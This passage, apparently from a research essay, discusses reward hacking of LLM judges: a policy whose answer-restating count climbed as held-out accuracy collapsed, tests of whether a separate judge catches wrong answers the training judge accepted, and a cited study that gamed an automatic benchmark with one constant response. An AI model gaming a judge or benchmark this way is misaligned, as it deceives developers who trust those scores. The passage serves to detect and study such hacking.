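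A more specific warning sign in the critic study was how often a response restated its own answer. In the 56% run, this count rose from 1.8 to 4.1 at the peak and 67.9 near the end. Its correlation with held-out accuracy was −0.87, compared with −0.51 for response length. The researchers found this pattern after the fact, in a single run, so another policy may decline in a different way.

A separate judge kept for evaluation can reveal errors peculiar to the training judge. Wang gave a Llama 3B model the wrong answers that the Qwen judges had accepted. A score of 0 means the Llama model accepted them at its usual rate for wrong answers, and 1 means it accepted all of them. Answers accepted by the weakest Qwen judge scored 0.05 and −0.18, while those accepted by the two stronger judges scored 0.07 to 0.36. Mistakes that a stronger judge misses may therefore also be harder for a second judge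 to catch, although some of the stronger judges' supposed mistakes were correct answers that Wang's software had misread. Wang also cites an experiment in which such errors transferred between families of judges.

Symmetrization is well suited to evaluations whose judge the policy wasn't trained against. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes using two separate judges, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5-nano, to compare trained policies in both orders. But a developer who repeatedly picks the version that such a judge prefers is also optimizing against it, though more slowly than training would. Deliberate cheating is faster. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Zheng, Pang and colleagues reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% with a model that gave the same response to every instruction.
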